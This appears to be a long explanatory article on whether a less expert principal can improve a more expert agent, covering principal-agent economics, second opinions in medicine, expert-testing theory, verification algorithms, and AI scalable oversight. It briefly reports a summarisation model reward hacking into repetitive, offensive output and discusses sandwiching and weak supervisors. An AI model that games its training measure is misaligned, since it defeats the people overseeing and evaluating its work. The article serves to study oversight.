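# Can a Principal Improve an Agent Who Knows More Than the Principal?

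## What it means to improve an agent who knows more

A principal relies on an agent, which may be a person or an AI system, to do a piece of work. Economists apply these terms to many relationships, such as those between a chief executive and a specialist, a lay board and the professionals under it, or a patient and a surgeon. In many of these, the agent knows far more about the work than the principal does, but the principal's aims still determine whether the work is good. The expertise gap is how much better the agent is than the principal at the task. Political theorists and management writers have long asked whether a principal can improve such an agent's work or can only choose or dismiss the agent. In the 2020s, AI safety researchers took up the same question because people had begun to supervise AI models that outperform them at some tasks.

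A surgeon proposes to fuse two vertebrae in a woman with chronic back pain, and she doubts that she needs the operation. She could have picked another surgeon at the start, or she could get plans from two surgeons and follow the plan she prefers. Both are selection, which means choosing among agents, or among finished pieces of work, without changing how any agent works. She could also dismiss her surgeon and appoint another, which is replacement. Or she could mention that the pain eases whenever she bends forward and ask why a smaller operation would not do, leading the surgeon to reread the scan and draw up a better plan. This is correction, an act of the principal after which the same agent does better work as judged by the principal's aims.

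A principal improves an agent who knows more if something the principal does causes that same agent to do better work. Replacing the agent with a better one does not count, although the two can look alike from outside. If deaths at a hospital fall after patients begin to complain, its surgeons may have become more careful, or the worst of them may have left. A threat of dismissal counts as improving a surgeon if it makes the surgeon more careful, but the dismissal itself does not, however much later patients benefit.

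A non-expert can achieve a lot without correcting the expert, by seeking a second opinion. Lenza, Buchbinder and colleagues (2017), in *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, followed patients in São Paulo whose insurers had advised a second opinion after a surgeon recommended spinal surgery. A rehabilitation physician and an orthopaedic surgeon examined each patient without knowing the first recommendation. A board of senior spine surgeons then decided the cases where those two favoured surgery or could not agree. Of the 425 patients who completed the process, 143 were advised to have surgery, and only 66 were advised to have the same treatment that the first surgeon had proposed. Asking a second expert to review the first one's work is escalation, and here it changed the advice most patients received. Comparing the opinions does not show which were right, and it provides no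 evidence that the first surgeons worked differently afterwards.

### What the principal lacks, and why the work falls short

The patient lacks several things that are easy to confuse. She lacks the skill to operate. She may also be unable to recognise a good result. People can often judge work they could not do themselves (someone who cannot cook can tell that the fish is burnt), but surgery is harder to judge because a back that stops hurting might have stopped hurting anyway. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was necessary or done well. Finally, the patient lacks facts that the surgeon has, such as what the scan and the examination showed.

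People can be better or worse at recognizing a good answer, and more time to study it can help. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* separates knowing the best answer from knowing how good a given answer is, and argues that the usual obstacle with AI systems will be the time this evaluation takes. People could come to understand almost any single action of a model if they studied it for long enough, but a model takes too many actions for them to study each one that closely.

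Even a principal who is cleverer than the agent may be unable to judge its work without facts that the agent has. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online AI alignment reference, gives the example of an agent that solves a Sudoku with many possible solutions and hands over only some of the filled squares. The overseer wants to know whether those squares belong to a complete solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but will probably find different solutions, which don't show whether the agent's squares are part of one. If the agent showed the whole grid, the overseer could easily check it.

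An agent may do poor work because they cannot do better or because they do not try. *Quality and Accountability in Health Care Delivery* (Das, Holla and colleagues, 2016) describes a clear case of agents not trying in rural India, where some doctors hold a public post and also run a private practice. The same doctors scored higher on every measure of quality in their private clinics. They had the same training in both places, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference, though working conditions may account for part of it.

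In *Analyzing Performance Problems*, the management trainers Mager and Pipe (1984) build a method on this distinction. They first establish whether a worker lacks a skill. A worker who never had it needs training, one who has it but seldom uses it needs practice, and one who uses it often but still does badly needs feedback. If skill is not the problem, they look for obstacles to remove, or for ways the workplace punishes good work or rewards workers for not doing it. When the principal cannot judge the work, the remedy also depends on what the principal lacks.

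| The principal lacks | If the agent cannot do better | If the agent does not try |
|---|---|---|
| Only skill at the task | Send back bad results; pay for training or tools; failing that, replace the agent | Reward good results directly |
| The ability to recognise a good result | Bring in a second expert to find the errors and explain them | Tie rewards to a second expert's review or to an outcome measure |
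| The facts the agent has seen | Get the full record to someone who can use it | Make the agent disclose the record, and inspect it |

An outcome measure is a result the principal can observe without understanding how the agent produced it, such as deaths or a passed test. It matters most to a principal who cannot recognise good work. If that principal pays for whatever makes a good impression, an agent who wants the money will learn to make good impressions. Rewards are useless for an agent who is already doing its best, as are lessons for one who already knows what to do. Elicitation means getting an agent to use ability it already has, rather than teaching it something new. It is the kind of correction that requires the least knowledge from the principal.

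### Overruling the expert and asking for a second look

A small calculation shows how a less expert principal could help. Suppose that an expert answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the principal 60%, and that their errors are independent, so that a question which defeats one of them is no likelier to defeat the other. Out of 100 questions, the average result is this:

| | Principal right | Principal wrong |
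|---|---|---|
| **Expert right** | 54 | 36 |
| **Expert wrong** | 6 | 4 |

The principal and the expert disagree on 42 questions, and the expert is right on 36 of them. A principal who overrules the expert every time they disagree gets 60 right answers instead of 90.

Suppose the principal instead asks the expert to review those 42 questions. They contain 6 of the expert's 10 errors. The review misses the other 4 because the principal made the same mistakes. If the expert corrects 3 of the 6, the expert's errors fall from 10 to 7. But an expert under questioning may also abandon some of the 36 correct answers. Abandoning 3 would cancel the gain, so the request helps only if the expert abandons fewer than 3 of the 36, or about 8%.

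In general, let the expert be right with probability *a* and the principal with probability *p*. Let *c* be the share of questioned errors that the expert mends, and *k* the share of questioned right answers that the expert abandons. The change in accuracy is

(1 − *a*) × *p* × *c* − *a* × (1 − *p*) × *k*.

This is positive when *k*/*c* is smaller than the principal's odds of being right divided by the expert's odds. Here those are 1.5 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the expert has to drop right answers less than one sixth as readily as wrong ones. If the principal tosses a coin, which amounts to questioning answers at random, the limit is one ninth. The principal's 60% accuracy therefore helps only a little, raising the share of errors among the questioned answers from 10% to 14%. The rest of the improvement comes from the expert's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on a second reading. An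 expert who gave way to half of all challenges, whether or not the answer was right, would correct 3 errors and make 18 new ones. If the principal tends to make the same mistakes as the expert, fewer of the errors are questioned.

Some small AI models correct about half of their errors when someone asks them to look again. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) put multiple-choice questions to four open models and answered every reply, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee derives the same break-even rule for this blanket challenge: it helps when the share of answers that were right at first is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). One model, Qwen3-4B, began with 85.9% right on a set of science questions, almost exactly the six in seven of the worked example. It corrected 49.6% of its errors and dropped 3.6% of its right answers, so its accuracy rose by 3.9 points. Another, OLMo-2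 7B, dropped 12.8% of its right answers on questions from the same set, and its accuracy fell by an estimated 1.2 points, too small a change to distinguish from zero. When Lee left Qwen3-4B less room to think by cutting its replies to 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it corrected only 21.3% of its errors and the gain disappeared.

The challenger in this experiment knew nothing, so the gains came purely from elicitation. Such gains are far from assured. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open models that revised their own answers with no new information. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 trials on yes-or-no questions about a text, in 10 of 28 on school arithmetic and in 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. The largest gains came where a model had started badly. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17% to 43% on the arithmetic, although it changed 19% of its initially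 correct answers to wrong ones. When Zhang varied the wording of the request on the yes-or-no questions, forceful instructions to switch answers added more harmful changes than useful ones, and a neutral request did the least damage. Both studies used open models, very small ones in Lee's case, and stronger systems may well behave differently.

Doctors who reconsider their diagnoses correct a smaller share of their errors. In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors* (2015), Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues asked 47 medical residents to diagnose 16 written cases quickly and then to reconsider every diagnosis carefully. The residents corrected 16 of the 436 diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, and abandoned 3 of the 309 correct ones. They gained more than they lost, but fixed under 4% of the errors. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that the residents lacked the knowledge to see their mistakes,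 so thinking harder could not help much. In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues made 167 physicians return to difficult cases, and the average score rose from 0.22 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Less experienced people may not benefit at all. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, the students were as likely to abandon a correct diagnosis as to switch to one.

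None of these experiments had a less expert person choose which answers to question. They measure what a second look can correct, but not how well a layperson can choose which answers need one.

### From Weber's officials to Drucker's specialists

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the problem its classic form in an essay on bureaucracy published after his death in 1920. Weber argued that a political master is a dilettante facing an expert, whether that master is a monarch, a parliament or a whole people with the right to remove officials. He added that officials increase their advantage by keeping what they know secret. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued scornful decrees on the abolition of serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

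Weber thought rulers had some means of controlling expert officials. A monarch could replace an awkward official who had no independent standing if plenty of candidates were waiting for promotion. Rulers also set up councils where experts argued from written papers, so that the ruler could use one expert to keep another in check, though Weber doubted that anyone could say in general how well this worked. A constitutional king often had more control over the administration than an absolute one, because he also heard public criticism, while the absolute monarch heard only what his officials told him. Most of these devices give the ruler facts or a choice of advisers. Weber offers them as historical observations and does not distinguish officials who came to work better from those who merely obeyed.

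By the late twentieth century the same gap had opened inside companies. In a 1993 book, excerpted in New Learning Online's *Peter Drucker on the New Knowledge Manager*, the management theorist Peter Drucker explained that bosses used to know their subordinates' work because they had held the same job a few years before, but in an organisation of specialists they have not held it. He went further in a later book, quoted in Batista's *Peter Drucker on Knowledge Workers, Management and Leadership* (2008), writing that specialists who do not know more about their job than their boss does are "no good at all".

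*The Coming of the New Organization* (Drucker, 1988) compares a manager to a conductor, who probably could not play the French horn but can direct the horn player's skill towards the joint performance. The manager sets goals and organises feedback that compares results with those goals. Drucker's best example is the British civil service in India. Each month, a district officer wrote down what he had expected to happen in each of his main tasks, what had happened, and why the two differed, and his superior in the provincial capital sent back a full comment. The superior could catch a bad forecast without having seen the district. Drucker says the system worked remarkably well but gives no measure of its success. The thousand officers were also carefully chosen young men, who might have governed much the same without the comments.

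### Labels, ratings and the "sandwiching" proposal

With AI models, people can change the agent itself. A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training alters. To train a model on labels, people first attach an answer, the label, to each of many examples. The training program measures how far the model's own answer is from the label and shifts the weights slightly to make the label more likely. After many repetitions, the model tends to answer new examples as the labellers would. When the labels are whole pieces of work for the model to imitate, such as summaries written by people, researchers call them demonstrations.

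In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read two of the model's answers and say which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict which answer people will prefer. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Picking the best of ten answers from a finished model is selection, but training the model on that choice can be correction, because it changes what the model does next time.

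A model trained on ratings can come to outdo the people who rate it, because they need only recognise good work, not have the skill to write good labels themselves. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on ratings of summaries, and it summarised Reddit posts better than the people who had written the posts. When they pushed the model too hard towards high scores, however, it produced repetitive and offensive summaries that the reward model rated highly. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training measure without doing what it was meant to capture. The researchers limited this with a penalty for straying too far from human writing.

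Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) starts from the point where raters can no longer reliably judge a model's answers. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, noticed that GPT-3, a language model of the time, had probably learned enough about illness to give better health advice than strangers on the internet. By default, it imitated those strangers instead. It resembled an agent who could do better but does not try, although the reason was that it had not been trained to give good advice. Cotra asked how people who understand less about illness than the model does could get its best advice, and how they would know when they had.

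The proposal was to study this with a model "sandwiched" between two groups of people, one more capable than the model at some task and one less capable. Researchers first train the model with demonstrations and ratings from the experts, to see how well it can do. Then they look for a way for the non-experts to train it to the same standard without the experts' help. For example, people who cannot program would train a model to write code, or people who know only English would train one to translate into French. The non-experts might split the problem into smaller parts, or use other models to explain technical terms and find relevant papers. Such methods are called scalable oversight, and are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided.

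Burns and colleagues later replaced the non-experts with a smaller AI model, a "weak supervisor" whose labels train a "strong model". John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that people who cannot evaluate the work will end up with work that merely looks good to them. Cotra's design addresses this objection as long as experts can check what the non-experts have accepted, but nobody can do this for a task at which the model is better than every expert.

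## What economic theory predicts about hiring and supervising experts

### Paying for results

Most economic models of supervision concern agents who could do good work but may not try. The principal cannot see how hard the agent works, and economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. The standard remedy is to tie pay to an outcome measure.

Suppose a factory owner hires a specialist to repair a machine. The owner knows nothing about the machine but can see whether it runs afterwards, and a running machine is worth $10,000. A careful repair works 80% of the time and a careless one 50%. Taking care costs the specialist $600 in time and trouble, and the specialist could earn $2,000 elsewhere. The owner offers a fee *w*, plus a bonus *b* if the machine runs. The specialist must expect to do at least as well as elsewhere, which is the participation constraint:

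*w* + 0.8*b* − 600 ≥ 2,000.

Care must also pay the specialist at least as well as carelessness, which is the incentive constraint:

*w* + 0.8*b* − 600 ≥ *w* + 0.5*b*.

The incentive constraint requires a bonus of at least $2,000, and with that bonus the participation constraint requires a fee of at least $1,000. The owner then pays $2,600 and keeps $5,400 on average. With a flat fee of $2,000, the specialist would not take care, and the owner would keep $3,000.

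The bonus counts as correction because the same specialist does better work. The owner still had to know roughly what care costs the specialist and how much it raises the chance of a successful repair, because a bonus of $1,500 would have been too small to change the specialist's behavior. The bonus also works only if care affects the outcome. If the repair succeeded half the time however hard the specialist tried, no bonus would satisfy the incentive constraint.

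Luck makes bonuses more expensive. A specialist who dislikes risk wants compensation for the chance that a careful repair fails anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study contracts in which pay rises in a straight line with measured performance. For a task that does not interact with others, the best rate of pay per unit of performance is

*B*′ / (1 + *r* *C*″ *σ*²).

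Here *B*′ is the value to the principal of a little more effort, *r* is the agent's dislike of risk, *C*″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome, and *σ*² is the variance of the error in the measure. If *r* and *C*″ are both 1, the principal should pay the agent the full value of extra effort when the measure is perfect, half of it when the error variance is 1, and a fifth when the variance is 4.

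*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this theory to systems in which one AI model hands subtasks to others. The supervising model does not see everything the others have read or computed, so their actions are partly hidden from it. But an AI model does not need money, and what would serve as a bonus depends on what its training has led it to pursue.

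### When the measure misses part of the work

Incentives are weaker when the performance measure is noisy, and they can make the work worse when the measure leaves out part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill what the tests covered. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating, which AI researchers would call reward hacking.

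Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that it can be best to pay no bonus, using the example of a contractor who renovates a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor attends to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. For a fixed wage, the contractor will work a certain number of hours and does not mind how they are divided between speed and detail, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible division. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, the contractor spends every hour on speed, because only speed earns extra pay, and the job is worthless. The homeowner therefore does best with a fixed wage, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

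The proof depends on the assumptions that the contractor does some work without a bonus and that an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other. The case for rewarding the measured task is stronger if the tasks support each other, as when teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking. A principal can also divide the work, giving the measurable tasks to one agent on high bonuses and the rest to another on a fixed wage.

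Some evidence fits the theory. Electronic component makers that found individual sales hard to measure were more likely to employ their own sales staff than to use independent representatives, who work on commission. Fast-food franchisees paid the parent company at most 10% of their sales, while managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that large bonuses would have led those managers to neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which franchisees have their own reasons to protect.

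The factory owner therefore needs to know more than the first calculation implied. If the specialist can get the machine running by disabling a safety switch, the specialist can earn the $2,000 bonus that way. An owner can use an outcome measure without knowing how to repair a machine, but needs some idea of what else could go wrong.

### Buying a diagnosis

The buyer of a credence good learns little even from the outcome. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the category in 1973, with repair services as a typical example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) reduces the problem to a car that needs either a minor or a major repair. The major repair fixes either fault, while the minor repair fixes only the minor fault. The owner knows the car is broken but not which repair it needs.

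A mechanic can exploit this in three ways. Undertreatment is doing the minor repair when the car needs the major one. Overtreatment is doing the major repair when the minor one would be enough. Overcharging is doing the minor repair and billing for the major one. The owner can detect undertreatment because the car still does not run, but after overtreatment or overcharging the car runs well.

Two kinds of protection can help an owner who knows nothing about cars. Liability stops the mechanic from doing a minor repair that leaves the car broken. Verifiability lets the owner prove which repair the mechanic did, for example by asking for the old parts. The owner still cannot tell whether the car needed that repair, so prices must be set so that the mechanic doesn't profit from choosing the wrong one.

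Suppose the minor repair costs the mechanic $100 and the major one $400. With verifiability alone, prices of $150 and $600 would make the major repair more profitable, and every customer would get it. Prices of $150 and $450 yield $50 either way, so the mechanic has no reason to choose the wrong repair. With liability alone, a single price for both repairs solves the problem. The mechanic cannot overcharge, because the bill is always the same, and gains nothing by doing more than the car needs. If a third of cars need the major repair, competition brings that price down to the average cost of $200.

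| Protection | What the mechanic may still be tempted to do | Prices that remove the temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability only | The wrong repair, in either direction | Equal profit on both repairs |
| Liability only | Bill for a major repair and do a minor one | One price for both |
| Both | A major repair when a minor one would do | No more profit on the major repair than on the minor one |
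| Neither | Always do the minor repair and bill for the major one | None |

Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that, with either protection, mechanics will voluntarily choose honest prices, because customers can work out from a price list whether a mechanic has a reason to cheat. This requires customers to know what each repair costs the mechanic, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit is a very strong assumption. The customers must also be alike. If some are more likely than others to have the major fault, a mechanic without competitors may diagnose the low-risk customers honestly and sell the rest the major repair whether or not they need it.

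A flat price keeps mechanics honest only if customers also stay with the mechanic who makes the diagnosis. Second opinions can expose a dishonest mechanic, but they can also undermine the flat price. At a single price of $200, owners with minor faults subsidise owners with major ones. If a second diagnosis is cheap, a rival can offer only minor repairs at $120 and take the profitable customers. The other mechanics, left with the major faults, have to raise their price. Some owners then pay for two diagnoses when one would have been enough.

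The model leaves out differences in skill between mechanics and the effort a diagnosis takes. With equal profits, a mechanic has no reason to lie about a fault, but also no reason to look hard for it. In *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, Bester and Dahm (2014) account for this effort and let payment depend only on the customer's own report of how things went. They find that the customer can always achieve the ideal outcome by hiring one agent to diagnose and another to treat.

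### Asking for advice or handing over the decision

Often the principal wants the expert's advice and will make the decision. In models of cheap talk, the expert can say anything at no cost and the principal cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a biased expert will then reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the proof that such ranges exist and repaired it. The theorem was correct.)

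Suppose the right budget for a bridge could be anything from $0 to $100 million, with every figure equally likely. The engineer knows the right figure but wants to spend $10 million more than that. The board cannot rely on an exact number from the engineer. If it took the number at face value, the engineer would add $10 million, and if it subtracted $10 million, the engineer would add more. But the engineer can credibly say whether the right figure is above or below $30 million. The board then spends the middle of the range, which is $15 million if the answer is "below" and $65 million if it is "above". When the right figure is exactly $30 million, the engineer wants $40 million, which is equally far from both budgets. The engineer prefers the $15 million budget for any lower figure and the $65 million budget for any higher one, and so has no reason to lie.

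If losses grow with the square of the error, the board's typical error falls from about $29 million without advice to about $18 million with it. A smaller bias allows more precise advice. An engineer who wanted only $1 million extra could distinguish seven ranges, while one who wanted $25 million extra or more could convey nothing.

Yet if the board let the engineer set the budget, the error would always be $10 million. A board that cannot check advice may therefore do better by handing over the decision than by asking for advice and then deciding itself. In this example, handing over the decision is better until the engineer's bias reaches about $29 million, at which point the board should ignore the engineer.

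Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal and an agent can each investigate a set of possible projects, some of them disastrous. A principal who has learned nothing approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because choosing for herself would be worse. The agent then has real authority even though the principal holds formal authority.

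The principal can regain control by investigating more, but this gives the agent less reason to investigate. Let *E* be the chance that the principal learns which project is best for her, and *e* the chance that the agent learns about the projects. The agent gains *b* when his favourite project goes ahead, and works until

(1 − *E*) × *b* = the burden of a little more effort.

The left side is the agent's gain from a slightly better chance of having a proposal, and it shrinks as the principal becomes more likely to overrule him.

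For example, suppose *e* = 0.8 × (1 − *E*). The best project is worth $100,000 to the principal, and the agent's favourite is worth 90% of that on average. If she never investigates, she averages 0.8 × $90,000 = $72,000. If she investigates enough to learn the answer half the time, the agent's chance of learning anything drops to 0.4. She then gets $100,000 half the time and an average of $36,000 otherwise. Her overall average falls to $68,000, so checking more closely leaves her worse off even before she counts her own time. If the agent's favourite were worth only 60% of the best project, the same checking would raise her average from $48,000 to $62,000.

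A principal who could benefit from leaving the agent alone may find it hard to keep her promise to do so. Aghion and Tirole point out that a heavy workload, an urgent deadline or a reputation for staying out of small matters can make the promise believable. An agent who expects interference may also withhold information that would make it easier for the principal to investigate.

In models where both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement or tax fraud, more inspection makes the agent behave better. Checking discourages effort when the principal may replace the agent's choice with her own. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal can learn everything the agent knows if she spends enough time on it, so the model describes a busy manager better than a patient who could never follow the surgeon's reasoning.

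These models usually assume that the principal knows how far the agent's aims differ from hers. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026), written with AI systems in mind, drops that assumption. It proves that a principal should be willing to delegate every kind of decision only if learning the agent's beliefs and values would lead her to agree with its preferences. But she can sensibly delegate particular kinds of decision to an agent with quite different values if it is accurate enough to make up for the difference.

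### Telling an expert from an impostor

All these arguments assume that the expert is knowledgeable. A principal who is unsure of this could test the expert by comparing forecasts with outcomes, but an impostor can pass many such tests.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) begins with an easy test. A weather forecaster gives a chance of rain each day, and the tester checks whether the average forecast matches the share of days on which it rained. An impostor can pass by saying 50% on the first day, then 100% whenever the forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days and 0% whenever they add up to more. If it rains on the first day, the total is half a day too low, so the impostor says 100% for the second. If the second day is dry, the total is half a day too high, so the next forecast is 0%. The gap never exceeds half a day, so after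 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the share of rainy days.

A stricter test, calibration, would catch this trick. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance, and similarly for every other figure. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test too, by choosing forecasts partly at random. The randomness is necessary because any fixed rule would fail if the weather were dry after every forecast above 50% and wet after all the others. *Calibeating*, a later paper on forecasting, cites their result as a reason to doubt that calibration is the right way to test expertise.

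Alvaro Sandroni and others then extended the result to broad classes of tests. Olszewski and Sandroni's version applies to any test that compares only the forecasts made so far with the events so far, and that is unlikely to fail a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, whatever those are. An impostor who knows the test can pass it almost as reliably as a true expert, whatever happens and however long the tester collects data.

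The proof treats forecasting as a game between the impostor and Nature, in which the impostor wins by passing the test.

1. Suppose Nature picks the weather by some set of probabilities and the impostor knows them. The impostor can report them and will probably pass, because the test seldom fails the truth.
2. So the impostor has a good reply to every set of probabilities that Nature could use.
3. The minimax theorem of game theory says that, in a game of this kind, a player with a good reply to every random strategy of the opponent also has a single random strategy that does almost as well against all of them.
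4. The impostor can work out that strategy from the test alone, without knowing anything about the weather.

A contract that pays forecasters in advance and punishes them if they fail does not work, for the same reason. If a true expert would accept the terms, so will an impostor, even one who considers only the worst case.

Testers can sometimes get around this by demanding a complete theory in advance, including forecasts for circumstances that have not arisen, because some tests of complete theories expose impostors. They can also rule out some theories from the start, at the risk of rejecting a true one. Keeping the test secret helps too, since no single strategy passes every test. An impostor's forecasts do harm only if someone relies on them, yet *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* points out that this literature does not specify what the tester gains by learning whether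 a forecaster is an expert.

Comparing rival forecasters works better, because an impostor can plan for any weather but not for a rival who knows more about it. Suppose one forecaster always says 50%, while another says either 90% or 10% and is on the right side on nine days out of ten. The bolder forecaster gave what happened a probability of 0.9 on each of those nine days and 0.1 on the other, while the rival gave it 0.5 every day. Multiplying the daily ratios of these probabilities favours the bolder forecaster by about 40 to 1. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that a comparison of this kind identifies a true expert facing an impostor, unless the impostor's forecasts are also close to the truth.

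Feinberg and Stewart (2008) check each forecaster's calibration separately for each forecast that the rival makes. If, on enough days, one forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain while the other gives 50%, at least one must fail, because it cannot rain on both 90% and 50% of those days. A true expert always passes this test whatever the rivals do, and impostors fail it for all but a small set of possible true probabilities. A similar test prevents several impostors from all passing by strategy even when no forecaster is a true expert, but it fails some true experts.

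So even selecting an expert, which seems easier for the principal than correcting one, can require a rival expert or a more demanding test. A test also doesn't improve the forecaster's ability.

### Consulting experts who disagree

Rival experts can also help a principal who has to make a decision now, and they are most useful when they can produce evidence. As *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, one line of research assumes that experts can withhold information but not lie about it, whereas in cheap talk they can say anything. If experts can't lie, a sceptical principal can take advantage of that even with a single expert, by assuming that anything the expert leaves out is unfavourable to the expert's case.

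Such scepticism requires the principal to know what the expert wants and what evidence the expert might have. In 1986, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that the principal can need to know much less of this when experts compete. Suppose a board must choose between two factory sites that it cannot evaluate. Two engineers know all the facts and favour different sites. If the board is about to choose the wrong site, the engineer who prefers the right one has a reason to present evidence against the board's choice. The board will reach the decision it would have made with full information as long as, for every mistake it might make, some informed party wants to prevent that mistake and can prove it is one. AI researchers rely on a similar argument in debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge.

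The argument fails if the board cannot follow the evidence, or if both engineers gain from the same mistake. For example, two surgeons who both earn more by operating have no reason to expose each other's unnecessary operations.

Experts with different biases can be useful even when they can't prove what they say. In 2002, Marco Battaglini proved that when a decision has more than one dimension, a principal can learn the whole truth from two experts however large their biases are, as long as the biases point in different directions. Suppose a board must set both the cost of a bridge and its completion date. One engineer wants to spend too much but has no bias about the date, and the other wants too much time but has no bias about the cost. The board can use the first engineer's advice to set the date and the second's to set the cost. Neither gains by lying, because each influences only the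 question on which their aims match the board's. The principal must know what each expert wants, and the experts must both know the right answer and not collude.

### Motive and ability

Bonuses, liability rules and equal profits change an agent's motives. They can make a capable agent try harder or stop cheating, but they cannot make it more capable. The theory of expert testing deals with ability, but only with how to identify it. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2008), a survey of research on how experts inform non-experts, describes the non-expert as making a decision, evaluating the expert's performance or incorporating the expert's opinion into their own beliefs. None of these roles involves improving the expert's ability.

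Aghion and Tirole's model comes closest to letting a principal improve an agent who knows more than she does. An agent with more freedom investigates harder and so knows more when he chooses, although he is no more skilled at investigating. The principal can also contribute her own knowledge. If she has given the agent the right to decide, and her investigation has succeeded while his has failed, she can suggest the project she prefers and he will carry it out. She can help him this way only when she knows more than he does about that decision.

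## When a weak checker can correct a strong solver

Economic theory has little to offer a principal who wants a more capable agent. But computer scientists have proved that a checker can catch errors in work it could not have done, and can sometimes get right answers out of a solver that makes mistakes. The solver is "strong" and the checker "weak" in the sense that the solver can carry out far more computing steps than the checker has time for. Each result depends on exact assumptions about the problem or how the solver goes wrong.

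### Catching a wrong answer

Multiplying two large tables of numbers, known as matrices, takes a lot of work. By the schoolbook method, two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns need a billion multiplications. In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper way to check someone else's answer. Suppose a program reports that *A* times *B* is *C*. The checker then does the following:

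1. Toss coins to make a list *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Reject *C* if the two results differ. Otherwise, start again with a new list.

Each round multiplies a matrix by a list three times, and each of these products takes at most a million multiplications. Ten rounds therefore take at most 30 million, or 3% of the schoolbook work. A right answer always passes, while a wrong one passes each round at most half the time and so has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten.

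To see why, suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program gives 51 instead of 50. With *r* = (0, 1), step 2 gives (22, 50) and step 3 gives (22, 51), which exposes the error. With *r* = (1, 0), both steps give (19, 43), so the check misses the error. In general, each wrong entry's error is multiplied by one coin toss. Whatever the other tosses are, the resulting errors in that row can add up to zero for at most one of that toss's two values.

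Freivalds' check assumes nothing about how the program makes its mistakes, but the program must give its answer before it has access to the coin tosses. For large matrices, recomputing the product will always take more work than checking it. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes a proof from November 2026 that the work of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices grows roughly as *n* to the power 9/4, while the work of checking grows only as *n*².

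In the small case, the two results differ in their second entry, so the error is in the second row of *C*. The checker can recompute that row alone, which takes a million multiplications for the large matrices. It can correct a few wrong rows with little work, but if every row is wrong, correcting them all means redoing the whole multiplication. Correcting the answer doesn't make the program any better at multiplying.

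### Getting right answers from a faulty program

In some cases, the checker can use a program's right answers to correct its wrong ones. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, call this self-correction. For example, a program might find remainders on division by 7 for numbers from 0 to 699,999 and get 5% of them wrong. Its user can add and subtract but cannot divide. For 100, the program gives a remainder of 3.

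Asking about 100 again would produce the same answer. Instead, the user picks a random number *r*, asks about 100 + *r* and about *r*, and subtracts the second reply from the first. With *r* = 45, the program reports 5 for 145 and 3 for 45, which makes the remainder for 100 equal to 2. With *r* = 62, it reports 1 for 162 and 6 for 62. The difference is −5, and adding 7 gives 2 again. The user collects 15 such votes and takes the most common result. (If 100 + *r* runs past the end of the range, the user subtracts 700,000, which is a multiple of 7 and so leaves the remainder unchanged.)

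In symbols, the user replaces *P*(*x*) with the majority of

*P*(*x* + *r*) − *P*(*r*)

over random choices of *r*. A vote can be wrong only if at least one of its two replies is wrong, which happens at most 10% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least 8 of the 15 votes are, which happens about once in 30,000 times.

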